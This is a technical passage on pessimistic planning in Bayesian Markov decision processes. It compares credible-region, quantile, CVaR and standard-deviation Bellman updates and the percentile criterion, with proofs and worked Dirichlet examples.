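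Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that no cleverly shaped credible region escapes this cost, and Lobo and colleagues adapted the theorem to MDPs. They compare a credible region with the ambiguity set that the quantile implies. For one $V$ and limited data, the implied set is just a half-space, all vectors $p$ with $p^\top V\ge g(V)$. Taken over all value vectors, these half-spaces intersect, for large $n$, in an ellipsoid with a radius of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$ posterior standard deviations. Every credible region must extend beyond it in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

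$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,1-\delta}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)}.$$

At $\delta=0.05$, the factor is about 2.5 for 10 states and 6.7 for 100. It is still 1.19 for two states, because a region around the mean guards against errors in both directions, while pessimistic planning only needs to guard against errors in one direction.

The small ellipsoid protects each fixed $V$ even though it often misses the true vector. It holds about 74% of the posterior probability with three next states and only about 2.5% with ten. Gupta explains this with half-spaces. When a planner takes the worst vector in a set, the resulting estimate is a lower bound for every $p$ whose value is at least as high. These vectors form a half-space that contains the whole set. If the set holds 95% of the posterior, the half-space holds more, often much more. A set can therefore be much smaller than a 95% credible region and still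 give a half-space that holds 95% of the posterior.

Petrik and Russell express the difference through the position of "for all". A credible region guarantees

$$\Pr\Big(\min_{q\in\mathcal P}q^\top V\le p^\top V\ \text{for all }V\ \Big|\ \text{data}\Big)\ge1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the ambiguity set. The weaker condition moves "for all $V$" outside the probability:

$$\Pr\Big(\min_{q\in\mathcal P}q^\top V\le p^\top V\ \Big|\ \text{data}\Big)\ge1-\delta\quad\text{for all }V.$$

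The first condition holds even if an adversary learns the true $p$ and then chooses the worst $V$ for it. The weaker condition is enough for a Bayesian planner, because $V$ is fixed given the data. In a frequentist analysis, $V$ varies across hypothetical datasets, so the concentration inequalities used to derive frequentist radii must account for that variation.

The gap is smaller in practice for two reasons. The theorem describes the limit of many visits to every possible next state, so the relevant $S$ counts only the states that the action can reach. The factor also falls as $\delta$ gets smaller. If a planner with 100 states splits $\delta=0.05$ evenly among them, each state gets $\delta=0.0005$ and the factor is 3.7 instead of 6.7. The region is still much larger than necessary, but such a planner would gain less from switching to the quantile than the factor at 5% suggests.

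Gupta also limits the result to quantities that are concave in the unknown probabilities. A set that protected even one particular convex quadratic function would need to be about as large as a credible region. A single Bellman update is linear in $p$, so it meets the condition. With limited data and three or more outcomes, there may be no smallest set that protects every $V$ separately, but a planner that computes the quantile for its current $V$ doesn't need one.

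### When the posterior is skewed

Lobo and colleagues illustrate a drawback of credible regions with the posterior $\text{Dir}(10,10,1)$. From a start state, one action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The third state has a mean probability of only 1/21, and the mean reward is 0.190.

At the 20% level, the L1 region, sized from 100 posterior samples, has a radius of 0.277. Its worst vector gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.18, which lowers the expected reward to 0.025. The reported 20% quantile of the expected reward is 0.17, but the exact value is 0.153. The first two states have equal rewards and can be merged, so the probability $p_3$ of the bad outcome follows Beta(1, 20), and the expected reward is $0.25-1.25\,p_3$. Solving $(1-x)^{20}=0.2$ gives $x=0.077$ and hence the quantile of 0.153. If the reported figure also came from 100 samples,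 its standard error would be about 0.012, so sampling could explain the difference. The exact quantile is still far above the L1 region's 0.025.

The region performs so badly because most of its radius comes from uncertainty about how the first two states split their probability. Each of their probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.106, compared with 0.045 for the third. That split has no effect on the reward, but the worst case still uses the whole radius to raise the third state's probability. The resulting level has about a 2% posterior probability of being exceeded, not 20%.

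The same example shows the weakness of the standard-deviation radius. The distribution of $p_3$ has a long upper tail, so the reward has a long lower tail, while a normal distribution is symmetric. The table compares the exact quantile with two multiples of the reward's standard deviation, which is 0.057.

| Level $\delta$ | Exact quantile | Normal, $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$ | Sub-Gaussian, $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ |
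|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.089 |
| 5% | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.052 |
| 1% | −0.007 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 0.1% | −0.115 | 0.015 | −0.020 |

The normal approximation is slightly too cautious at the 20% level but already too optimistic at 5%, and the error grows as the level gets stricter. This affects planners that split their allowed error probability among many state-action pairs, because each pair then gets a strict level.

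The last column uses a larger multiple, which Lobo and colleagues derive for sub-Gaussian posteriors. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution, whose variance is called the proxy variance. Every Dirichlet distribution is sub-Gaussian because its entries are bounded. But *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) points out that the actual variance is only a lower bound on the proxy variance. The derivation holds for a proxy covariance, but the table uses the posterior covariance, as a planner would if it equated the two. With that substitution, the estimate is still safe at 5% but too high at 1% and 0.1%.

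Another multiple of the standard deviation, $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$, works for every distribution with the given mean and variance, and Gupta builds an ambiguity set from it. It equals 4.4 at the 5% level and gives a lower estimate of −0.057 in this example. Covering every possible shape of distribution makes the estimate very conservative at strict levels. At 0.1% the multiple is 31.6, and the planner would subtract 1.79 from a reward whose whole range is 1.25.

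Skew can also make the normal approximation too pessimistic. With the signs of the rewards reversed, the rare outcome earns 1 and the others −0.25. The 5% quantile is then −0.247, but the normal approximation gives −0.284, which is below the worst possible reward. A planner with a Dirichlet posterior can avoid both errors by computing the quantile exactly when merging leaves two groups of next states and estimating it by sampling otherwise.

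### Why the tail follows a KL divergence

The Gamma construction used for sampling also shows how fast the lower tail falls. Let $\tau_i=n_i+\alpha_i$, and let $G_i$ be independent Gamma variables with shapes $\tau_i$ and scale one. Since $p_i=G_i/\sum_jG_j$, the event $p^\top V\le g$ is the same as

$$\sum_i G_i\,(g-V_i)\ \ge\ 0.$$

For any $\lambda\ge0$, the probability that a sum is non-negative is at most the mean of $e^{\lambda\times\text{sum}}$. For independent Gamma variables, this mean is a product, so

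$$\Pr(p^\top V\le g)\ \le\ \prod_i\big(1-\lambda(g-V_i)\big)^{-\tau_i},$$

as long as every bracket is positive. Choosing the best $\lambda$ turns the right-hand side into

$$\exp\big(-(n+\alpha_0)\,K(g)\big),\qquad K(g)=\min\big\{\text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q):\ q^\top V\le g\big\}.$$

The exponent is the smallest divergence from the posterior mean to any transition vector with a value of $g$ or less. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) proves the matching bound on the upper tail for all positive Dirichlet parameters. Replacing $V$ with $\max V - V$ gives the bound on the lower tail.

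The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters. Sanov's theorem fixes the true distribution $p$ and gives the probability that the observed frequencies resemble $q$, with exponent $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. A posterior fixes the data and varies the true distribution, so the vector that varies is the second argument instead of the first. In *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums*, Belomestny, Ménard and colleagues (2023) describe their result as a sharp finite-sample version of this inverse of Sanov's theorem.

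The shape of the divergence explains the table for $\text{Dir}(10,10,1)$. Close to the mean, the divergence grows like the squared distance divided by twice the variance, as in the exponent of a normal distribution. Further out, for a rare bad outcome with probability $x$, most of the divergence comes from the term $-\ln(1-x)$, which grows nearly in proportion to $x$ when $x$ is moderate. The tail therefore changes from normal to roughly exponential. A normal approximation has only the squared term, so far from the mean it assigns far too little probability to bad transition vectors.

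As a radius, the bound is safe but loose. In the same example it gives lower estimates of −0.06 at the 5% level and −0.24 at 0.1%, compared with exact quantiles of 0.076 and −0.115. Gupta uses it to define the ambiguity set

$$\Big\{q:\ \text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n+\alpha_0}\Big\},$$

which protects every fixed $V$ at level $\delta$. The cutoff resembles the one for the highest-density region, with $\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\chi^2_{S-1,1-\delta}/2$. The two numbers are identical for three states. For 100 states at the 5% level, they are 3.0 and 61.6. For large $n$, Gupta's set is 1.49 times as wide as the small ellipsoid at the 5% level, whatever the number of states.

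The bound is loose only in the factor before the exponential. *From Dirichlet to Rubin* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) studies planners that explore by overestimating values, which need the upper tail to be heavy enough. For integer parameters and enough pseudo-counts on a state with a very high value, it shows that the tail probability is at least $e^{-(n+\alpha_0)K}/(n+\alpha_0)^{3/2}$, where $K$ is the corresponding divergence for the upper tail. Belomestny and colleagues replace the exponential with the tail of a standard normal variable at $\sqrt{2(n+\alpha_0)K}$, apart from a small factor and a shift of one count. Their result requires large parameters for both the best and the worst next state. $\text{Dir}(10,10,1)$ has a parameter of only 1 for the worst, so the sharper formula is not guaranteed to hold there.

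The exponential bound also leads to a radius with two terms. In Tiapkin and colleagues' version it is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}_{\bar p}(V)\ln(1/\delta)}{n+\alpha_0}}+\frac{3b\ln(1/\delta)}{n+\alpha_0},$$

where $b$ is the range of $V$. The first term has the $\sqrt{\text{Var}(V)/n}$ rate of the standard-deviation radius. The second has the $1/n$ rate of a transition that has never occurred, and it dominates when the variance is small or the data are few. The constants suit proofs better than planning. For $\text{Dir}(10,10,1)$ at the 5% level, the formula subtracts 0.74 from the mean, whereas the exact quantile subtracts 0.11.

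## Pessimistic Bellman updates built from the posterior

A pessimistic planner runs value iteration with a lower estimate $L_{s,a}(V)$ in place of the expected next-state value:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma L_{s,a}(V),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Each way of measuring the posterior's spread gives a different $L$. Below, $\beta$ is the allowed probability of an overestimate at one state-action pair, and $\delta$ is the total allowed probability for the whole policy.

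Rectangularity allows all the updates below to treat one state-action pair at a time. For general ambiguity sets, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a fixed policy, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), and every optimal policy may have to be randomised and history-dependent.

### Shifting probability to the worst next state

The credible-region update minimises $p^\top V$ over all transition vectors within L1 distance $\psi$ of the posterior mean $\bar p$. This is a linear program, but a simple procedure solves it exactly:

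1. Sort the next states by their value.
2. Add $\psi/2$ to the probability of the worst next state, or less if its probability would exceed one.
3. Take the same amount away from the other states, starting with the best and moving to the next best whenever a probability reaches zero.
4. Compute the expected value under the resulting vector.

The three-state posterior $\text{Dir}(4,3,6)$ has mean $(0.308, 0.231, 0.462)$. With $V=(2,1,0)$ and the 95% radius $\psi\approx0.58$, the procedure moves 0.29 of the probability from the first state to the third, which lowers the expected value from 0.85 to 0.27. With $\psi=0.8$, it would empty the first state and also move 0.09 from the second to the third.

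All pairs share the same $V$, so the planner needs to sort the states by value only once per round. Each pair then takes a number of steps proportional to the number of next states, as in ordinary value iteration. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact method that also handles weighted L1 distances. The method starts from a set containing only the mean and follows the worst vector as the set grows. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020), by the same three researchers, reports speedups of up to four orders of magnitude over a leading linear-programming solver.

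Weighting the L1 norm can remove much of the L1 region's excess pessimism. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) first solve the mean model to get approximate values. They then give more weight to errors in the probabilities of next states whose values are far from the median, which makes the region narrower in those directions, and resize the region so that it again holds the required posterior probability.

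In the earlier example with posterior $\text{Dir}(10,10,1)$ and rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, both good outcomes have the median reward, so the rule puts all the weight on the bad one. The region no longer has to cover uncertainty about how the good outcomes split their probability. At the 20% level, this raises the lower estimate from 0.025 to about 0.135, close to the exact quantile of 0.153.

### Fitting the sets to the value function

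A planner could build a smaller set if it knew which value function it would end up with. But that value function depends on the set. Petrik and Russell tackle this circularity with an algorithm called RSVF, short for "robustification with sensible value functions". It keeps a list of candidate value functions and works as follows:

1. Put an initial value function on the list.
2. For each pair and each candidate $v$, compute the posterior quantile $g(v)$ of $p^\top v$. The vectors with $p^\top v\le g(v)$ form a half-space.
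3. For each pair, find the smallest L1 ball that touches the half-spaces of all the candidates. A linear program chooses its centre and radius together.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls to get a new value function.
5. Stop if every pair's ball also touches the half-space of the new value function. Otherwise, add that function to the list and return to step 2.

Touching the half-space is enough because the ball then contains a vector whose value is at most $g(v)$. The worst vector in the ball therefore also has a value of at most $g(v)$, so the estimate is safe for that $v$.

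For $\text{Dir}(4,3,6)$ and the two candidate value functions $(0,0,1)$ and $(2,1,0)$, the 5% quantiles are 0.245 and about 0.475. The first half-space requires the third probability to be at most 0.245, and the second requires it to be at least 0.525, so no vector lies in both. The smallest ball that touches both has a radius of about 0.28, half that of the credible region. Its worst-case values for the two candidates are exactly their quantiles, but there is no guarantee for a third value function.

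RSVF may never stop, because each new candidate changes the balls, which changes the solution, and the new solution may fail the test again. Petrik and Russell suggest limiting the number of rounds and then using the credible region for any pair that still fails. This replacement changes the value function, so the planner has to recheck the other pairs. The rechecking ends because a credible region is safe for every value function and each recheck either passes or replaces at least one more pair's ball.

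### Taking the quantile directly

The quantile update of Lobo and colleagues avoids this search by recomputing the quantile for the current value function in every round:

1. Draw $M$ complete transition models from the posterior.
2. Start with $V=0$.
3. For each pair, compute $p^\top V$ under all $M$ models and take the empirical $\beta$-quantile as $L_{s,a}(V)$. A selection algorithm finds it without sorting the whole list.
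4. Update every state's value and repeat from step 3 until the largest change is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$.

The stopping rule ensures that the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the values the iteration converges to. At those values, the quantile is computed for the same value function that the planner returns, which is the condition RSVF searches for.

A less compute-intensive update subtracts $k$ posterior standard deviations of $p^\top V$ from its mean. It needs no sampling and takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary update.

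Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) averages the worst $\beta$ share of the draws instead of taking the quantile. It is never above the quantile, so it is at least as safe, and it is usually more pessimistic. Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as one of the coherent risk measures, each of which equals a worst case over some set of reweighted distributions.

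For CVaR, the reweighting may multiply the posterior density by at most $1/\beta$ at any point. CVaR is the lowest value of $p^\top V$ among the mean transition vectors of the posteriors reweighted in this way. The set of these vectors does not depend on $V$, so planning with CVaR amounts to solving an ordinary robust MDP. The quantile generally cannot be written as a minimum over a fixed set.

### The choice between A and B

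The table gives each update's estimate of the success probability for the two actions from the opening example, assuming uniform priors. Action A succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, and action B succeeded in 3 of 4.

| Update at the 5% level | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, no pessimism | 0.598 | 0.667 |
| L1 credible region | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Quantile | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Mean minus 1.645 standard deviations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
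| CVaR | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A planner picks B if it uses the posterior mean and A if it uses any of the four pessimistic updates. The switch doesn't require much pessimism, because A's quantile is higher than B's at every level below about 29%.

### Why value iteration converges

Two properties of $L$ are enough to prove that the iteration converges. $L$ is monotone, meaning that if $V\le W$ in every state, then $L(V)\le L(W)$. Also, adding a constant $c$ to the value of every state adds $c$ to $L$.

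Both properties hold for a single transition vector because its probabilities are non-negative and sum to one. They also hold for the minimum over a fixed credible region. Raising $V$ cannot lower $p^\top V$ in any posterior draw, so it cannot lower the quantile of the draws. The same reasoning applies to CVaR.

Now take any two value functions $V$ and $W$, and let $c$ be the largest difference between them in any state. Then $W-c\le V\le W+c$, and the two properties give

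$$L(W)-c\ \le\ L(V)\ \le\ L(W)+c.$$

The update multiplies this gap by $\gamma$ and adds the same reward to both sides. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap. One round therefore reduces the largest difference between two value functions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, a property called $\gamma$-contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the update leaves exactly one value function unchanged, and value iteration converges to it from any starting point. Lobo and colleagues prove this for the quantile, and Han and colleagues for coherent risk measures.

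The proof requires the same $L$ in every round. A planner that uses sampled models should therefore keep the same $M$ models throughout, as Lobo and colleagues do. These models themselves form a discrete posterior, so the proof also applies to the empirical quantile. In RSVF, the proof applies to each solution of the robust MDP but not to the outer loop, which changes the sets.

### When subtracting standard deviations fails

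The standard-deviation update has the second property but can violate monotonicity, so an action's estimated value can fall when one of its outcomes improves. With $\text{Dir}(10,10,1)$ and $k=1.645$, the estimate is 0 if all three next states are worth 0. Raising the third state's value to 1 adds 0.048 to the mean but 0.075 to the penalty, so the estimate falls to −0.027.

The derivative shows when this happens. Let $m=n+\alpha_0$ be the total count, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of $V$ under $\bar p$. The estimate is then $L=\mu-k\sigma/\sqrt{m+1}$, and its derivative is

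$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_i}=\bar p_i\left(1-\frac{k}{\sqrt{m+1}}\cdot\frac{V_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The derivative is negative if state $i$ is far enough above the mean, measured in standard deviations. A state with probability $\bar p_i$ can be at most $\sqrt{(1-\bar p_i)/\bar p_i}$ standard deviations above it. Substituting this limit shows that the update is monotone for every $V$ only if each possible next state has a total count, including pseudo-counts, of at least

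$$k^2\,\frac{m-(n_i+\alpha_i)}{m+1}.$$

For $k=1.645$ and a large $m$, this is about 2.7. Under a flat prior, an unobserved next state has a count of only 1, so monotonicity can fail at any visited pair with an unobserved next state.

The failure can also stop value iteration from converging. Suppose a state gives a reward of −1 per step, and the system stayed there in all 19 recorded visits. The only other possible next state is a terminal state with value 0. With a flat prior, the probability of leaving follows Beta(1, 20). If the current value of the first state is $v<0$, the next-state value has mean $0.952v$ and standard deviation $0.045|v|$. With $k=1.645$, the lower estimate is $1.027v$, as if the probability of staying were above one. With $\gamma=0.99$, each iteration replaces $v$ with $-1+1.017v$, so the value falls without limit, even though staying forever would have a value of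 only −100. The 5% quantile update converges to about −80.

A planner can prevent the divergence by keeping $L$ at or above the lowest value in $V$, which gives −100 in this example. This limit keeps the values bounded but does not restore monotonicity in general, because $L$ can still fall within the allowed range when a value in $V$ rises.

### From one step to the policy's true value

The updates only make each one-step estimate pessimistic. To show that the computed value $\hat V$ is a lower bound on the true value of the chosen policy $\pi$, we need three premises:

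1. The iteration has converged, so $\hat V(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma L_{s,\pi(s)}(\hat V)$ in every state.
2. In every state, $L_{s,\pi(s)}(\hat V)\le p^\top\hat V$, where $p$ is the true transition vector for the chosen action.
3. The ordinary Bellman update for $\pi$ under the true probabilities, written $T$, is monotone.

The first two premises give $\hat V\le T\hat V$. By the third, applying $T$ to both sides preserves the inequality, so $\hat V\le T\hat V\le T^2\hat V$ and so on. Repeatedly applying $T$ converges to the policy's true value, so the true value is at least $\hat V$ in every state.

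The third premise always holds because true probabilities are non-negative. The argument does not need the pessimistic update to be monotone, so the standard-deviation update also gives a lower bound if it converges and its one-step estimates are low enough at $\hat V$.

Only the second premise is uncertain. Each of its $S$ inequalities fails with posterior probability at most $\beta$, so the probability that any of them fails is at most $S\beta$. Setting $\beta=\delta/S$ therefore makes $\hat V$ a lower bound in all states with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. Lobo and colleagues use this value. Petrik and Russell use the stricter $\delta/(SA)$, where $A$ is the number of actions, which also covers actions the policy never takes. With 50 states, five actions and $\delta=0.05$, $\delta/S$ is 0.001 and $\delta/(SA)$ is 0.0002.

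Adding up the failure probabilities is only slightly conservative when the posteriors are independent. With 50 independent inequalities, the exact level for each would be 0.00103 instead of 0.001.

Behzadian and colleagues prove that $\delta$ need not be split across state-action pairs if the planner has a single set of complete transition models with posterior probability $1-\delta$. Their own algorithm still uses the $\delta/(SA)$ split to size a separate region for each pair, although they call this split impractical for large numbers of states and actions.

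### Why the guarantee need not cover every policy

Given the data and the posterior draws, the policy $\pi$ and $\hat V$ are both fixed, so the chance that a one-step estimate is too high is the same as for a policy specified in advance. The guarantee therefore doesn't have to hold for all policies at once, even though a planner with 50 states and five actions could have chosen any of $5^{50}$ deterministic policies.

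A frequentist can't use this argument, because the chosen policy and the estimation errors vary together across possible datasets. The Bayesian bound doesn't have to account for that dependence, but its stated probability relies on the prior being right.

The credible region gives a stronger guarantee that holds for all policies simultaneously, which matters if you want a single 95% statement about a list of policies.

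### What the split costs

Stricter levels lower the estimates most where data are scarce. The quantiles for A and B are 0.52 and 0.34 at the 0.05 level, about 0.45 and 0.12 at 0.001, and about 0.42 and 0.08 at 0.0002. Splitting the 0.05 allowance among 250 pairs gives the 0.0002 level, which lowers A's estimate by about a fifth and B's by about three quarters.

It also makes the quantile much harder to estimate by sampling. With 1,000 draws, on average only 0.2 fall below the 0.0002 quantile, so the planner has to use the lowest draw. That draw is above the true quantile with probability $(1-0.0002)^{1000}$, or about 82%, so the estimate is usually not pessimistic enough.

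A planner needs about $\ln(20)/0.0002$, or 15,000, draws per pair for a 95% chance that the lowest draw is below the 0.0002 quantile. It needs about 43,000 draws per pair for a 95% chance that this holds at all 250 pairs. The lowest of so many draws may be well below the quantile. Estimating the quantile itself, with about 10% error in the share of the posterior below the estimate, takes around 500,000 draws per pair. Under the $\delta/S$ split, the 15,000 and 500,000 fall by a factor of about five, and the 43,000 falls somewhat further because the condition has to hold at only 50 pairs.

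Lobo and colleagues give a formula for the number of draws needed to estimate a quantile within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\zeta$. For small $\varepsilon$, it is

$$M\approx\frac{\ln(2/\zeta)}{2\eta^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the posterior density of $p^\top V$ at the quantile. For B, this density drops from 0.53 at the 5% level to about 0.01 at 0.0002, so the formula requires roughly 2,900 times as many draws for the same accuracy. That is far too many, because it ignores how rarely draws land in the extreme tail. The usual large-sample variance of an empirical quantile, $\beta(1-\beta)/(M\eta^2)$, implies an increase of only about twelvefold.

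When two actions have similar quantiles, sampling error also tends to make the planner choose the one whose sampled quantile is too high, which is a small version of the problem pessimism was meant to solve. The planner can correct for this by evaluating the finished policy with a fresh set of draws, which requires more computing time but no more data.

The running time is manageable for small tables. With rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula of Lobo and colleagues gives 66 rounds. An ordinary round takes 12,500 multiplications for 50 states and five actions, and the quantile update takes $M$ times as many. With 1,000 models, the 66 rounds take about 825 million multiplications, which run in seconds. With 43,000 models, storing the transition probabilities alone takes over 4 gigabytes, unless each action can reach only a few next states.

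A planner can avoid sampling by taking the worst vector in Gupta's KL-divergence set. At the 0.0002 level, this gives about 0.40 for A and 0.05 for B, compared with exact quantiles of 0.42 and 0.08. The set does not depend on $V$, so the update is monotone and value iteration using it always converges.

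## One-step pessimism and pessimism about the whole return

The pessimistic updates lower each one-step estimate separately, and the guarantee for the whole policy comes from adding up the chances that each estimate is too high. Someone who has to approve a policy would rather have a single statement about its return, for example that it is at least 0.28 with 95% posterior probability. The best guarantee of this kind is often higher than the one the updates produce, and a different policy may achieve it.

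### The percentile criterion

Let $J(\pi,P)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ from the starting state when the transition probabilities are $P$. Under the posterior $P$ is random, so each policy has a whole distribution of possible returns. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study a criterion that ranks policies by a low quantile of this distribution:

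$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr\big(J(\pi,P)\ge y\mid\text{data}\big)\ge1-\delta$$

The solution is a policy and a guarantee $y$. Setting $\delta=0.5$ maximises the median return, and letting $\delta$ approach zero leads to the worst case.

This is the natural target for a pessimistic offline planner. $J$ already averages over the randomness of the transitions, so the quantile covers only epistemic uncertainty. It covers all of that uncertainty at once, which lets errors in different states offset each other. Behzadian and colleagues also favor this target because, if $y$ is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or choose another method before deploying the policy.

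The guarantee is easy to compute for a fixed policy. The planner draws complete models from the posterior, solves for the policy's value in each, and takes the quantile of those values. Finding the best policy is much harder, and Delage and Mannor proved that this is NP-hard for general posteriors.

If the posterior consists of 100 equally likely models, a planner at the 5% level may ignore five of them and has to do well in the other 95. This is difficult because there are about 75 million ways to choose the five, and the best choice depends on the policy. A mixed-integer program can represent the choice with one yes-or-no variable per model. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) takes this approach and applies it to disaster relief.

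According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, the problem remains NP-hard when the transition probabilities are known and the uncertain rewards have a general distribution. If the rewards are Gaussian, however, every policy's return is normally distributed, so its quantile is its mean minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, and standard convex solvers can find the best policy.

For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor use an approximation. They maximise

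$$F(\pi)=\text{value of }\pi\text{ in the mean model}+\text{second-order correction},$$

where the correction is the one that Mannor and colleagues derived for the posterior mean of a policy's value. If $N^*$ is the number of visits to the least-visited state-action pair, the resulting policy falls short of the best percentile by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{\delta N^*}$.

With enough data on every pair, maximising an approximate mean also nearly maximises the quantile, because each policy's mean and quantile are close. Chebyshev's inequality explains the rate. A policy's return falls more than $1/\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations below its mean with probability at most $\delta$, and the standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N^*}$.

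The approximation is therefore weakest where pessimism matters most. A single unvisited pair makes $N^*$ zero and the bound infinite, even if the other pairs have thousands of visits. $F$ is also not a guarantee, so a planner that uses it has to compute the guarantee separately. In the earlier Start–End example, where $X$ is the unknown probability of staying in Start, ten visits with five stays give $F=1.345$ at $\gamma=1/2$, while the 5% quantile of the value is 1.16. Maximising $F$ is a non-convex problem, although Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that global search finds useful policies in practice.

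### A chain of quantiles is not the quantile of the return

Suppose the system starts in state $s_0$ and reaches state $s$ with an unknown probability whose posterior is Beta(9, 3). Otherwise the process ends with no reward. In $s$, the planner can take action A from the opening example, whose success probability has posterior Beta(61, 41). A success gives an immediate reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, so the return from $s_0$ is 0.9 times the product of the two probabilities.

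The quantile update works backwards from $s$, whose value is set to 0.52, the 5% quantile of A's success probability. The 5% quantile of the probability of reaching $s$ is 0.53, so the value of $s_0$ is $0.9\times0.53\times0.52$, or about 0.25. This is lower than the 5% quantile of the whole return, which is about 0.28.

The chain of quantiles is lower because it assumes a low probability at every step. Each probability has a 5% chance of being as low as its quantile, but the two are independent, so there is a 0.25% chance that both are. The return can also fall below the chained value if one probability is extremely low and the other is ordinary. Together, these cases have a 2.1% chance of occurring, so using the 5% quantile at each step gives the 2.1% quantile of the return.

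The difference can also change the policy. Suppose $s$ has another action, C, which succeeded in 15 of 22 trials, so its posterior under a flat prior is Beta(16, 8).

| Action in $s$ | 5% quantile of its success probability | Chain of 5% quantiles from $s_0$ | 5% quantile of the return from $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Beta(61, 41) | 0.52 | 0.247 | 0.278 |
| C: Beta(16, 8) | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.290 |

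The quantile update chooses A. The percentile criterion also chooses A if the process starts in $s$, but it chooses C if the process starts in $s_0$. From $s_0$, much of the uncertainty is about whether the process reaches $s$. C's wider posterior adds little to that uncertainty, and its higher mean outweighs the addition. Value iteration stores one best action for each state regardless of where the process starts, so it cannot represent this preference.

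The gap grows with the number of steps. If a return is the sum of $H$ independent, normally distributed contributions, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chain subtracts $1.645\,H\sigma$ from the mean, while the quantile of the sum is $1.645\sqrt H\,\sigma$ below the mean. After 25 steps, the chain's penalty is five times too large.

However, chaining 5% quantiles is not always safe. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 4% chance of a flaw that would ruin the policy. The 5% quantile at each step does not reflect the flaw, but the chance of at least one flaw is 34%. A Dirichlet posterior with a tiny pseudo-count on a disastrous next state behaves similarly. This is why the general guarantee needs the stricter level $\delta/S$. In the example with $s_0$ and $s$, using a level of 2.5% for each state lowers the estimate for A to 0.22, and the posterior probability that the true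 return is below 0.22 is about 0.8%.

### Probabilities drawn once or redrawn at every step

How far the chain overshoots also depends on whether the transition probabilities are static (fixed throughout the process) or resampled (changing independently at every step), a distinction Benyamine and colleagues make. A planner with a log from one unchanging system faces the static case.

In the example with $s_0$ and $s$, the system uses each pair at most once, so the distinction makes no difference. It matters in the Start–End example, where the agent may use the same unknown $X$ many times. With static probabilities and a uniform prior, the value is $1/(1-\gamma X)$, which rises with $X$, so its 5% quantile is $1/(1-0.05\gamma)$. Solving the quantile update $V=1+0.05\gamma V$ gives the same value.

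When the transition probabilities are fixed, it is therefore correct to assume a low $X$ on every visit to a single state-action pair, because $X$ is the same on each visit. The excess pessimism comes from combining different pairs, whose errors are independent. If the probabilities are resampled on each visit, a bad draw on one visit doesn't make a bad draw on the next more likely, so the quantile update would be too pessimistic even with a single pair.

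Static problems are also harder to solve. Under the percentile criterion, there may be no optimal stationary policy, and the best action can depend on the history as well as the current state, because earlier transitions are evidence about the probabilities that still apply.

### Which criteria obey a Bellman equation

One possible response to the trouble with the quantile is to look for another risk measure that value iteration can handle exactly. A risk measure turns an uncertain value into a single number, as the mean and the quantile do. It obeys a Bellman equation if applying it to one more step, with a policy's risk-adjusted values as the next-state values, gives those same values again.

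Benyamine and colleagues characterise the risk measures that do so in every MDP with independent states and no gaps in the set of possible transition probabilities. They consider measures that depend only on the distribution of the value and never fall when the value rises in every possible model. For static probabilities, only the essential infimum and essential supremum (the lowest and highest values that the posterior does not rule out) qualify. For resampled probabilities, the expectation also qualifies.

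The proof shows that such a measure must be additive, meaning that the risk-adjusted value of a sum of independent quantities equals the sum of their risk-adjusted values. Neither a quantile nor CVaR, the average of the worst cases, is additive. For example, two independent standard normal variables each have a 5% quantile of −1.645, but their sum has a 5% quantile of −2.33, not −3.29.

The measure must also scale with its argument, so that doubling a value doubles the result. Together, the two properties imply that the measure gives the same number for one uncertain quantity as for the average of many independent copies. That average approaches the mean as the number of copies grows, so a measure that responds continuously to the distribution has to be the expectation. The essential infimum is an exception because it does not respond continuously. The lowest possible value of the average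 stays the same however many copies there are.

In the static case, the mean value does not satisfy the Bellman equation, as the Start–End example shows. With $\gamma=1/2$ and a uniform prior, the mean value of Start is 1.386, but applying a Bellman update to it gives $1+\tfrac14\times1.386=1.347$.

The theorem requires the equation to hold in every MDP, so a quantile can still satisfy it in some MDPs, as it does in Start–End. The theorem also assumes that the same measure applies at every state and depends only on the distribution of values.

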